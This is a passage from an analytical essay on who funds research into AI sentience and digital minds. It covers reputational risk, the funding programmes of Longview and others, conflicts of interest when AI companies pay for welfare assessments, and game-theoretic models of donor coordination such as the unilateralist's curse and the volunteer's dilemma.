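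Moskovitz answered that "less is less", meaning that less exposure still brings less criticism. This is true, since nobody can attack a programme that does not exist, but cutting a programme avoids only the criticism it would have attracted. According to the commenter's evidence, Good Ventures would have avoided far more criticism by giving up its work on AI catastrophe, which it kept. Moskovitz also said that the cuts fell where "low conviction" met "highest pain potential", so expected pain was not enough by itself to prompt a cut.

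The best argument that digital minds would bring trouble came from a commenter whose highly educated friends found it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds, and often flatly disagreed with doing so. The commenter could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley who cared more about robots that don't exist than about millions of people suffering now. Habryka replied that a hostile writer can make anything sound terrible, and that the ease of doing so does not predict real damage to anyone's reputation. He has a point, but digital minds are surely one of the topics that make such an article easier to write.

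Press attacks on donors over AI sentience grants seem to be rare, and a search turned up none. The 2025 coverage listed in *Digital minds in 2025*, from outlets such as the BBC, The New York Times and Wired, consists largely of explainers and interviews with researchers. People in the field compiled that list, so the selection may be biased in their favor. Critics such as Suleyman have attacked the research but not its donors.

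This absence is only partly reassuring, because so few grants have been made. If each publicised grant had a 10% chance of provoking a hostile article, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten grants provoked none. A donor can therefore rule out that nearly every grant causes a scandal, but not that one in ten does. A grant from someone as well known as Moskovitz might also be riskier than those made so far.

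Refusing a grant may not end a donor's association with the work. One participant noted that news articles still described Lighthaven, a conference venue run by Habryka's organisation, as belonging to effective altruism, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it. If reporters treat the movement as one thing, a donor known for supporting it gets some of the blame for work that others in it fund.

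### Wild animal research as a comparison

Research on wild animal welfare offers some hope that an odd subject can become ordinary. An animal advocate made this point in 2024, and was extremely confident that Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation, would never have existed without the field's riskier early work within effective altruism. The advocate was also fairly confident that it now posed no PR risk to the movement. When another commenter asked for examples of bad press about wild animals or shrimp, the advocate conceded that these areas had not had PR trouble in the past and that people only perceived them as risky.

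That concession weakens the claim that science made a scandalous idea respectable, because the idea may never have been very scandalous. It also suggests that donors can overestimate this kind of risk. But the evidence is one supporter's impression, and nobody in the thread offered data on what outsiders thought before or after.

Researchers on AI sentience may also find it harder to follow the same path. Biologists already had accepted ways to study disease, hunger and stress in wild animals, so they could publish useful work without first persuading anyone that a deer can suffer. Researchers on AI sentience have no accepted measure to start from, and their central question is the one that people find strange. They could begin with more conventional projects, such as studying how users react to chatbots or how models describe their own internal states, and some already do.

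Good Ventures stopped funding wild animal research in 2024. If the advocate was right that outsiders saw the field as ordinary science, its reputation was probably not the main reason, and Good Ventures may have found the research less convincing than work on farm animals. In that case, a better reputation would have done little to restore the funding.

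## Who pays for the work, and what they choose to fund

While Good Ventures stayed out of the field, a handful of other philanthropic funders and a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, supported research on digital minds. Few of them publish what they spend on this research. Their announcements also mix money already paid with money they have promised or only said they would consider giving, which can make the field look richer than it is.

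### Longview's calls for proposals

Longview Philanthropy has done the most to organise this giving. In May 2025 it launched a consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. The consortium issued what *Digital minds in 2025* describes as the first large-scale funding call specifically for this subject. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* offered research fellowships for people with a doctorate or similar experience, shorter fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects such as founding an organisation. It did not include a total budget.

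Zach Freitas-Groff, the economist at Longview Philanthropy who runs the programme, called the strategy "hits-based", meaning that he would try various approaches and see which succeeded. In his announcement for Longview, he estimated that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full time and described himself as one of a few grantmakers.

After the round closed, Longview Philanthropy still had about $2.5 million in proposals that it had vetted and judged ready to start but could not fund. Its *Digital Sentience Fund* used the figure to appeal to new donors. That sum would support 25 researchers for a year at $100,000 each, which is a lot for a field of a few dozen people. This suggests that money was limiting the field in 2025, although Longview judged the proposals by its own standard and had a reason to advertise a gap. The figure doesn't show how much the consortium paid out,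 or whether other donors later funded the remaining proposals.

No list of the 2025 awards appears to be public, though Longview Philanthropy says it will share information about its grantees on request. It offers access to the Digital Sentience Fund mainly to donors giving over $100,000 and sends the fund's reports only to donors. Longview says this privacy lets it support confidential projects and ones with a wider range of possible outcomes.

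Longview opened a second call in 2026, with a deadline of 24 July. It expected typical grants for applied work to start at $50,000 to $2 million. It also offered research fellowships of one or two years at $55,000 to $150,000 a year, plus research, travel and computing costs. The 2025 version, Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, set an upper limit of $125,000 for fellows whom Longview paid directly. These figures don't show the size of the programme, since ten grants in the typical range could cost anywhere from $500,000 to $20 million. A search up to December 2026 found no results from the call.

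### The other philanthropic funders

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that works on AI welfare, conflict involving AI, and the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. According to its EA Forum entry, it made around $30 million in grants across these areas in 2025, and its past grantees include the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. It has not published how much of the $30 million went to AI welfare. It expects to expand its grantmaking significantly.

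The Navigation Fund, which the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb finances, has transferred its part of the consortium's work to the Astera Institute, a research organisation that McCaleb co-founded. Longview notes the transfer on its fellowships page, adding only that Astera will continue developing the work. Since McCaleb has ties to both organisations, the transfer probably did not change the number of independent donors in the field.

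Astera also intends to spend over $600 million in the next decade on neuroscience, in a programme led by Doris Tsao that will study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. The results may eventually help people judge whether AI systems are conscious, because many proposed tests for AI consciousness come from theories of human consciousness. But counting this money as AI welfare funding would be misleading, because it is for research on brains and would far exceed everything else in the total.

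Despite Good Ventures' change of position in October 2025, a search found no Coefficient Giving programme or call on digital minds by December 2026. Lack of money probably doesn't explain this. In July 2026 Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit working on AI alignment, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It also opened a call for new global health funds that offered $50 million or more to the largest applicants. Coefficient may have recommended individual grants for digital minds without opening a programme, as it did in Montreal in 2021.

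The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses expert panels to allocate donors' money, recommended about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. Roughly $29 million of this was for AI. The available breakdown has no category for digital minds, so any funding for work on them is counted under a larger category.

### How much money there is

No reliable total exists for funding in this field. The largest published figures cover several causes, and the figures for digital minds alone are amounts a funder was seeking or offering.

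| Funder | Published figure | Status of the money | Amount for digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, all causes | Over $50 million in 2025 | Directed to more than 50 projects | Not published |
| Longview, after the 2025 round | About $2.5 million | Sought from new donors | All of it |
| Longview, 2026 call | $50,000 to $2 million per typical grant | Offered to applicants | All of it, but the total is unknown |
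| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million in 2025 | Given in grants | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025 | Recommended | Not published |
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient | None | Willing to consider recommendations | Unknown |
| Astera, neuroscience | Over $600 million in ten years | Planned | None that should be counted |

Freitas-Groff's headcount gives a better sense of scale than any of these. If "a few dozen" people meant 40, and each cost $150,000 a year including overheads, the field would have cost about $6 million in 2025. That is a guess, and it leaves out people who work on the subject part-time. But even if the true cost were three times as high, Coefficient's commitment to Resolution would fund the whole field for almost nine years. Research on digital minds is therefore cheap enough for a single donor to change its prospects. A grant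 of $2 million, the top of Longview's typical range, would cover a third of the estimated $6 million annual cost.

### What funders prefer to pay for

Longview considers the shortage of people the main obstacle to progress, and much of the work it wants to fund is therefore field-building (conferences, mentorship and support for newcomers). Its recommendations to donors have included a programme that places fellows with established researchers for three to twelve months, and the planning of a new think tank. It has also promoted a book tour for *The Edge of Sentience* by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, as an example of careful public communication.

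The field has grown in roughly the ways Longview hoped. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that by early 2026 three programmes, the Future Impact Group, MATS and SPAR, were running fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. Two organisations had also started: Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies the consequences for society. Without a list of awards, nobody outside Longview can tell how much of this would have happened anyway.

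In 2026 the programme put more weight on specific technical problems. Freitas-Groff, announcing the new call for Longview Philanthropy (2026), said that researchers had neglected valence, or what makes an experience good or bad, compared with whether AI systems are conscious at all. He wanted more work on when a model's reports about itself are accurate. He also wanted research on AI agents that trade or otherwise deal with each other, because agents were acting more autonomously than a year earlier. He had become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or seem to.

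In 2025 the research fellowships were mainly for computer scientists, neuroscientists and others in technical disciplines, while legal scholars and applied social scientists had to be "exceptional". The 2026 call listed law, medicine and applied social science alongside the technical subjects. Philosophy was on neither list, so in 2026 a philosopher without other qualifications would normally have needed a project grant or a career development fellowship instead.

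Longview Philanthropy still funds philosophy that bears on strategy, on valence, or on how people should treat AI systems, but it is less likely to fund purely theoretical work on the nature of mind. A paper on how courts should handle a machine that might be sentient would therefore have a better chance of funding than a paper on whether computation can ever produce experience. The theoretical question could settle the practical one, since the court would have nothing to protect if computation can't produce experience. But philosophers have argued about that question for decades without agreeing, and a donor who wants results within a few years can reasonably doubt that one more paper will settle it. Philosophers can also work on it in ordinary university posts, whereas few employers would pay someone to test whether a language model's self-reports are reliable.

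Longview has less control over its research fellows than these preferences suggest. It asks for research plans only to judge applicants and does not tie the money to a project, so fellows can follow unexpected results. It influences research mainly through whom it admits and the signals it sends to people choosing what to work on.

Some potential donors disagree about what the money should achieve. In the comments on a post about Longview's funds, one reader tentatively declined to endorse the Digital Sentience Fund. The reader expected it to support miscellaneous studies and recruit people who would ask whether current AI systems are conscious or how to improve their welfare soon. They thought researchers should start from the very distant future, when digital minds might spread through space in enormous numbers, and work backwards to what would improve it. Freitas-Groff replied that he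 also wanted to improve the long-term future, as long as the work had a fairly direct connection to the wellbeing of AI systems. He thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to do this.

The disagreement matters most for recruitment. If the critic is right, people the fund attracts to study today's chatbots will keep studying them, and Longview will not be able to redirect them later. But a donor who isn't a longtermist might prefer that, because research on present systems could be useful even if nobody can influence the distant future.

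### Where reputation enters the decision

Reputation is a documented reason only for Good Ventures' refusal in 2024, where it was one of several. For the other funders, it is at most a possible reason.

Longview says it prefers open-minded research to advocacy because the field is highly uncertain. That reason is sufficient by itself, since someone who doesn't know whether a system can suffer has little basis for demanding rights on its behalf. A campaigner for chatbot rights would probably also attract more ridicule than a neuroscientist, but the preference would make sense even if advocacy were popular.

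Longview's offer to fund message development and publicly trusted experts is closer to a concern about reputation, but the reputation is the field's, and the stated aim is a more thoughtful public debate. One reader who disagreed with the fund's critic thought funders should help build a good reputation. The reader argued that the kinds of digital minds people create will depend largely on political decisions, so a community known for good research will have more influence when those decisions are made.

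Longview also reports privately to donors on its funds for AI risk and nuclear weapons policy, so the secrecy is not a special precaution for digital minds. It could still protect people who don't want to be associated with the subject, and Longview may value that. Longview's public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants that year, none of which Longview describes as work on digital minds. The public fund is for reducing global catastrophic risks, and a study of whether AI systems suffer doesn't obviously belong there. That is a simpler explanation than reputation, though reputation might also be a reason.

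The Navigation Fund's transfer to Astera and the lack of a Coefficient programme are even weaker evidence. Neither organisation has said it was worried about appearances. Coefficient's uncertainty in 2025 about where digital minds should fit could cause a delay even if nobody there feared criticism.

### When AI companies pay

Anthropic supports the field mostly through its own staff and models. It supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report that urged companies to prepare for the possibility of AI systems with interests. It has since assessed the welfare of its models, run a fellowship programme that includes work on the subject, and arranged for Long's group, Eleos AI, to make its own assessment of Claude Opus 4. It has not published the total it spent on this work.

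Anthropic has a $5 million grant programme whose name could be mistaken for that of an AI welfare fund. It funds independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing, according to Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. A study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier could qualify, but the programme is not for studying whether the chatbot itself has any welfare. Conscium, another private company, provided seed funding for PRISM, a nonprofit that runs workshops and a podcast on machine consciousness.

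A company that pays for research on its own system has a financial interest in the results. It also trains the system, controls access to it before release, and can decide whether to invite the same researchers back. Even honest researchers may, without noticing, choose gentler questions or soften their conclusions.

The company has commercial reasons to want different findings, which makes the bias hard to correct. Strong evidence that a model suffers could oblige the company to change or withdraw a profitable product. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies have little commercial incentive to build conscious systems, because most of their revenue comes from businesses that want machines to work without breaks. But a hint of an inner life might make a chatbot more appealing to people who use it for companionship.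 The most profitable finding for a company could therefore be that its model might have feelings and is content.

Anthropic has published some findings that are awkward for the company. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model expressed discomfort about being a product and had a less positive impression of its situation than its predecessor. In the document setting out Claude's intended values, it acknowledges that competition and limited time and resources affect how it treats the model. These admissions count against the idea that Anthropic suppresses everything awkward. They can't show what it chose not to study, and a cynic could say it made them because a little candour is good publicity.

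Outside assessments help, but they are not fully independent either. Eleos examined a second Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026. According to a third-party summary, *Eleos AI Research*, it relied mainly on interviews in which the model described itself. Anthropic had trained the model, so even an independent interviewer could collect answers that the company had shaped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Mythos Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that the company's welfare assessments could not be trusted. That warning is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is also a product of training and can't be treated as impartial.

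The safeguard Eleos has stated most clearly concerns its methods. Long warns readers to treat models' self-reports with caution, but thinks researchers should still ask for them, partly because they may become more meaningful as models improve. This protects readers from taking an interview too literally, but it doesn't reduce the pressure on a small organisation that depends on a company for access. Eleos had three people in late 2025, according to Rodriguez, and MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* lists expanding engagement with leading AI companies among the organisation's current priorities.

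Staff also move between companies and the groups that study them. Eleos's chief scientist, Dillon Plunkett, was previously an Anthropic Fellow, according to MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, and its managing director, Rosie Campbell, led a team at OpenAI, according to NYU's notice of a 2025 event. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field this small, and people who have worked inside a company know which questions to ask. It is unclear from the published accounts of the two Claude assessments whether Anthropic paid Eleos for them or could have stopped it from publishing its findings. Knowing that would be more useful than knowing where Eleos's staff used to work.

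Organisations in neighbouring fields have adopted stricter financial rules. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to its policy *We are committed to transparency*. Where practical, it charges these developers market rates so that charitable donors don't subsidise them. The Collective Intelligence Project works with AI companies but currently takes no money from commercial partnerships. A group that does the same avoids financial dependence, but it may end up doing useful work for a rich company at a charity's expense.

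Philanthropic funders can have the same conflict of interest. Macroscopic Ventures invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. If it still holds the shares, their rising value could help pay for its planned expansion, but it would also own part of a company whose products its grantees study. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded a good deal of AI safety work, led the first of those rounds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about organisations that evaluate AI companies, argues that such arrangements should be disclosed even when the evaluations are critical, and notes that no regulator requires this in AI safety. Disclosure would let readers take into account any stake Macroscopic still has in Anthropic, though it wouldn't remove the conflict.

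Limits on company money also work only if someone else will fund the research. Under a 10% cap like FAR.AI's, an organisation with $900,000 from other sources could accept $100,000 from AI developers. If a donor worried about its reputation withdrew $600,000 of the outside funding, the limit would fall to about $33,000. The organisation could then cut its annual budget from $1 million to about $333,000, or relax its rule and rely more on the companies whose systems it studies. A donor who leaves to avoid controversy may therefore make the remaining research easier to dismiss as the work of companies with products to sell.

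## What changes when several donors decide separately

Moskovitz wanted other people to pay for research on digital minds and to share the work of overseeing and defending it. Berger also argued for more donors when he announced the refusal. He thought so many fields relying on one funder was a structural risk, and that new donors would make those fields more stable, partly by reducing the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend as the largest funder.

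The proposal to spread work across funders works best for burdens that donors can divide. If a programme takes 200 hours a year of oversight and answering critics, two donors can do roughly 100 hours each. They can't divide damage to AI safety's image, because it hurts the people who work on AI safety whichever donor funds the programme. One commenter argued that attacks on the effective altruism movement would be just as strong if a different group funded the work, and that Open Philanthropy would therefore gain little by distancing itself. Moskovitz claimed only that spreading work across funders reduces some of the risks some of the time.

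Another participant thought more donors could make things worse. New funders might care less than Good Ventures about the movement's reputation, and nobody could then limit support for projects likely to cause trouble. The participant cited FTX, which had quickly funded things that looked bad and, in the participant's opinion, were bad. The participant liked both better PR and more diverse funding but didn't expect the movement to get both. The harm done by FTX's grants is hard to separate from the harm done by its collapse, but the general worry doesn't depend on FTX.

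### When one willing donor is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled this worry mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for people to take a harmful action too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

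In the model, each of *N* actors estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. No actor is selfish or biased towards acting. But the most optimistic actor decides what happens, and the more actors there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the true value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the parallel in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

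If each of *N* donors independently has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful grant for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five donors and a *p* of 20%, that chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Giving every donor a veto creates the opposite problem, because one donor's mistake can block a good grant. If each of five donors independently has an 80% chance of recognising that a grant is good, all five will agree only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

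Less extreme rules do better. The figures below assume that each donor judges correctly 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a good grant goes ahead | Chance that a harmful grant goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only donor | 80% | 20% |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| At least two of five | 99% | 26% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 6% |
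| All five | 33% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring a second donor removes most of the extra risk and blocks almost no good grants. It helps only if the second donor judges the grant independently. Someone who joins because the first donor seems sensible adds money without reducing the risk.

Whether five donors deciding separately do better than one depends on the proposals they receive. Compared with a single donor, they fund about 20 percentage points more of the good proposals and 47 points more of the harmful ones. If a harmful grant does as much damage as a good one does good, five donors do better as long as fewer than about 30% of proposals are harmful. If a harmful grant does ten times as much damage, that limit falls to about 4%. Donors therefore have more reason to consult each other about a publicity campaign for chatbot rights than about a laboratory study of models' self-reports, which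 is much less likely to do serious harm.

### Whether the curse applies to AI sentience

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can share their information and reasoning, or require a more favourable estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 with two actors, or 1 with four. They can also defer to a majority vote, real or imagined.

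A donor who imagines how the others would vote has to know why they refused. Good Ventures' refusal to fund research on digital minds in 2024 should not count as a vote against that research, because Moskovitz did not think the work was bad on balance. Another donor who funded it would not have been overriding his judgment. A refusal from a donor who thought the research was harmful would be a much better reason to hesitate.

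Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they earlier decided it was a bad idea. Leaving them out skews the result in favour of acting. If donors to digital minds research consulted only each other, they would hear only from people who had already decided the field was worth funding. They should probably also ask funders of AI safety, whose grantees might share any reputational damage.

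The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. That is doubtful when the harm is reputational, because a grant from Good Ventures would link digital minds with AI safety more visibly than the same grant from an obscure donor. Good Ventures could therefore be right to refuse a grant that someone else should make. This is a good argument for Moskovitz's proposal if outsiders can tell the donors apart.

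Donors tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same reports and often share advisers. If each of five donors has a 20% chance of funding a harmful grant, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 67% if their mistakes are independent and 20% if their mistakes are identical, so the real figure is probably between the two. Donors who make the same mistakes also miss the same good grants, so an applicant rejected by one would gain little by approaching the other four.

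Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have brought independent action closer to the best level. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, takes up the concession about history.

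That second reply weakens the case for conformity here. Donors considering research on AI sentience have reasons to hold back that are unrelated to whether it would do good, such as fear of ridicule and lack of time. If these reasons lead them to fund too little of it, asking them to defer more to each other would make the shortage worse.

### When each donor would rather someone else paid

Donors can also fund too little even when they all agree that the work is good. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit the whole group, and everyone loses if nobody makes it, but each person would prefer that somebody else did.

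Suppose that each of *N* donors gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them funds a project. Each donor who funds it bears a burden *c*, which is less than *b* and can include time and criticism as well as money. A donor who funds the project ends up with *b* − *c*. A donor who doesn't fund it gets *b* if at least one other donor does.

The standard solution is a symmetric equilibrium, in which every donor refuses with the same probability *q* and none can do better by behaving differently. For that to hold, paying and refusing must be equally attractive:

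*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).

This simplifies to *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *N* donors refuse is *q*^*N*, which is therefore (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If paying costs a quarter of what each donor would gain, two donors each refuse 25% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays is about 6%. With five donors, each refuses about 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to about 18%. That chance approaches 25% as the number of donors grows. Each donor gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as by paying for certain, so the donors don't gain from the presence of others.

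A reluctant donor who leaves the work to others could therefore find that the others are doing the same. But the game assumes that every donor would pay if nobody else would. This doesn't seem to have been true of Good Ventures in 2024, since Moskovitz did not offer to pay if no other donor came forward.

In that situation, it helps if the reluctant donor is open about it. Suppose four donors think a fifth might pay, but the fifth never will. Each of the four still refuses about 71% of the time, so the chance that nobody pays is 25%. If they learn the truth, each decides as one of four donors rather than five, and the chance falls to about 16%. Berger's public announcement of the refusal helped in this way. One participant wished that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures had also explained the hazards they saw in each field they were leaving, so that other donors could make informed decisions.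 That explanation would also have partly remedied the unilateralist's curse.

### How people behave in the volunteer's dilemma

Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew. They could explain this by adding some randomness to their model of people's choices. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) similarly reports that experiments find each person does less in a larger group, but typically don't find that the group fails more often.

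Real donors also differ in how much they mind paying. In Diekmann (1993), *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, 328 students in Mannheim made choices in versions of the game with two or five players. In one two-player version, volunteering cost one player 20 points and the other 80, and both got 100 if anybody volunteered. Oddly, in the calculated equilibrium the player with the *lower* cost would refuse 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Instead, students with the low cost refused 16% of the time, and those with the high cost 93%. They seem to have expected the player with the lower cost to volunteer. The pattern was much less clear in groups of five, where the differences in cost were also smaller.

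Smaller donors to AI sentience research might wait for Good Ventures to act because it has the most money. This could be a mistake if the main burdens of a grant are the attention it requires and the criticism it attracts, since a less prominent donor with fewer programmes may bear these more easily. Moskovitz's belief that a dominant funder discourages others from giving is consistent with smaller donors waiting, though nobody has tested this explanation in this field.

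Differences between donors can also make a larger group better off. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) show that when costs vary, average welfare rises with group size even where the chance of success does not, because each new donor might be someone for whom the cost is small.

Donors can also coordinate by talking to each other. Diekmann's original paper found a definitive answer to how a rational player should act only when players could communicate freely. In an experiment in *More than words* (Feldhaus and Stauf, 2015), one player could send a message about whether they intended to volunteer, which made the outcome more efficient even though the message wasn't binding. Cooperation can also last among donors who deal with each other for years. *On the repeated volunteer’s dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) finds that sufficiently patient players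 can sustain an efficient arrangement indefinitely, because anyone who breaks it loses the others' future cooperation. A consortium such as Longview's gives donors regular opportunities to make such arrangements.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a game in which people volunteer anonymously and only one volunteer has to do the work. A larger group is still more likely to end up with no volunteers, so taking turns at random wouldn't solve the problem.

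New donors would help much more if each one reduced the reputational risk for the rest. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models costs that fall exponentially with the number of volunteers, and shows that a larger group can be more likely to succeed if the cost is low enough. With the earlier ratio of 0.25, every additional funder would cut everyone's cost by three-quarters, and the chance that nobody funded the work would be under 1% with either two or five donors. Reputational risk probably doesn't fall that steeply, but the second funder of an odd subject has an easier time than the first, because outsiders can no longer treat the grant as one rich person's eccentricity. This is perhaps the best version of Moskovitz's case for more donors.

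The game also assumes that a second payment is wasted, but in a field with many unfunded proposals, a second donor can pay for a different project. Several donors may then each contribute something and still leave the field short of money. The game can't represent this outcome because a project in it either happens or doesn't.

The volunteer's dilemma seems to describe donors' behaviour on AI sentience better than the unilateralist's curse does. Moskovitz thought the research was valuable but wanted somebody else to take it on, and Longview later had proposals that it had vetted but could not fund. The curse is a more serious concern for projects whose value donors dispute, especially public campaigns.

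### Who pays to find new donors

Donors also tend to leave the work of finding new donors to one another. Habryka had worked on Lightspeed Grants, a programme to help funders beyond Jaan Tallinn distribute money to important causes. He said that Open Philanthropy declined to pay for its development and operations, and that staff had discouraged this kind of work over the years. He added that it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn was better placed to pay. That may well be true, but a useful project that two donors want to succeed can go unfunded when one leaves it to the other to pay.

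Moskovitz said he was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time and energy. Another commenter said that fast-growing businesses often put 20–60% of their spending into sales and marketing, whereas donors tend to give charities only what their work costs. They thought it might be reasonable to spend 20–40% of Open Philanthropy's money on growth. That seems high for a field that had trouble funding the research itself, but a much smaller share could pay for someone to look for donors.

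### Regranting and endowments

A donor could instead try to create an independent funder. In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary that chooses the final grantees. The donor can usually stop renewing the money, so the intermediary has a reason to avoid upsetting them. One commenter proposed an endowment, which would be a large single payment to a legally independent organisation. If that organisation funded something weird, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

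Moskovitz had once proposed an independent endowment himself. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept its independence as an answer, and he came to agree. He thought the world would hold him and Tuna responsible for whatever followed from their decisions, even if other people made the choices in between. He cited the blame they received in San Francisco over the prosecutor Chesa Boudin, whom a past grantee had later supported. If critics held Good Ventures responsible for a grantee's politics, they might well hold it responsible for an independent endowment's grants too.

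The example shows that a donor can get blamed for decisions they had no part in. It's weaker evidence about how much an endowment would help, because Good Ventures chose that grantee directly but could announce in advance that it had no say over an endowment's grants. Unlike a philosophy fellowship, a city prosecutor also affects many voters who have strong opinions about crime. An endowment might therefore reduce the blame for research on AI sentience without removing it.

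An endowment would save more time, because somebody else would read the proposals and oversee the grants. But it would not meet Moskovitz's other objection. He said he wanted agency over Good Ventures' grants and that it mattered to him where money came from, so he would still feel responsible for grants he could no longer refuse.

Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still be held responsible for an endowment's grants. He also thought that donors damage trust when they add layers between themselves and a project to avoid being associated with it. But he favoured endowments because they would make funding more diverse, even if they didn't protect Good Ventures. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

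An endowment adds an independent donor only if its staff decide for themselves. Habryka doubted that a new donor could get independent advice from Open Philanthropy, because its staff would keep taking Moskovitz's preferences into account. He guessed, without much confidence, that some staff should leave and start a separate organisation if a donor of more than about $200 million appeared. Moskovitz hoped that other donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent. He said his apparent power came from the lack of alternative funders rather than from formal control, and he offered to leave the board. Another participant thought Habryka was somewhat too pessimistic. They guessed that many think tanks had started with a single funder and come to advise many, with a reputation distinct from the first funder's, but they expected this to take time.

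## Whether reputation may decide how a cause is classified

In October 2025 Good Ventures' adviser, soon to become Coefficient Giving, was still deciding where research on digital minds fitted among its programmes. It could reasonably ask which of its staff understood the subject and what other work the research resembled. A nervous funder might also ask which heading would attract the least ridicule. There is a fairly simple argument that the risk of ridicule should not affect the classification, though it needs some revision.

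### The argument against

1. A category should group problems that call for the same values, evidence and expertise.
2. A donor's exposure to criticism is a fact about the donor, not about the problem.
3. Facts about the donor don't change which values, evidence or expertise a problem calls for.
4. So a donor's exposure should not affect how anyone classifies the problem.

In a 2025 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Alexander Berger explained that categories matter because a philanthropist's programmes largely determine whom they hire, who their peers are and which organisations they consider. He compared programmes to the streetlight under which someone looks for lost keys. Within each area, Coefficient tries to compare grants in a shared unit.

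This works only if the projects within an area are alike in the relevant ways. If a study of pain in language models is grouped with projects to stop terrorists from misusing AI, staff have no obvious unit for comparing them. They may also have nobody who can judge the study's experiments.

Reputational exposure depends on the donor. If Moskovitz and a little-known donor each offered $200,000 for the same study, newspapers would probably take an interest only in Moskovitz, but the study would need the same neuroscientists either way. Reputations also change over time. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that an interest in AI safety had seemed "a lot weirder" ten years earlier. A funder that sorted causes by respectability would have had to reclassify AI safety as its reputation improved, even if the research had stayed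 the same.

### Categories as tools for teams and budgets

One objection is that foundations also sort causes for practical reasons. They need somebody to read each proposal, a budget to pay for it and a manager to answer for the result. If the only qualified person with time to spare works on AI safety, it may be sensible to send her the proposals on AI sentience, even if they would ideally go elsewhere.

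Two funders can also draw the boundaries between causes differently without either being wrong. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, issued by a consortium, invited proposals on aligning AI models with compassion and on governing societies that contain highly agentic AI. Another funder might put both topics under AI safety.

Biologists have the same difficulty classifying tigers. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, imagines a zoo that keeps Bengal and Sumatran tigers. The zoo has one species of tiger if animals belong to the same species whenever they can produce fertile offspring together, but two if a species is the smallest distinguishable group with a shared line of descent. Biologists need more than one definition because the interbreeding test doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually. Ludwig argues that scientists' choices between such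 schemes often depend on values other than the pursuit of truth, and that these values have a legitimate role.

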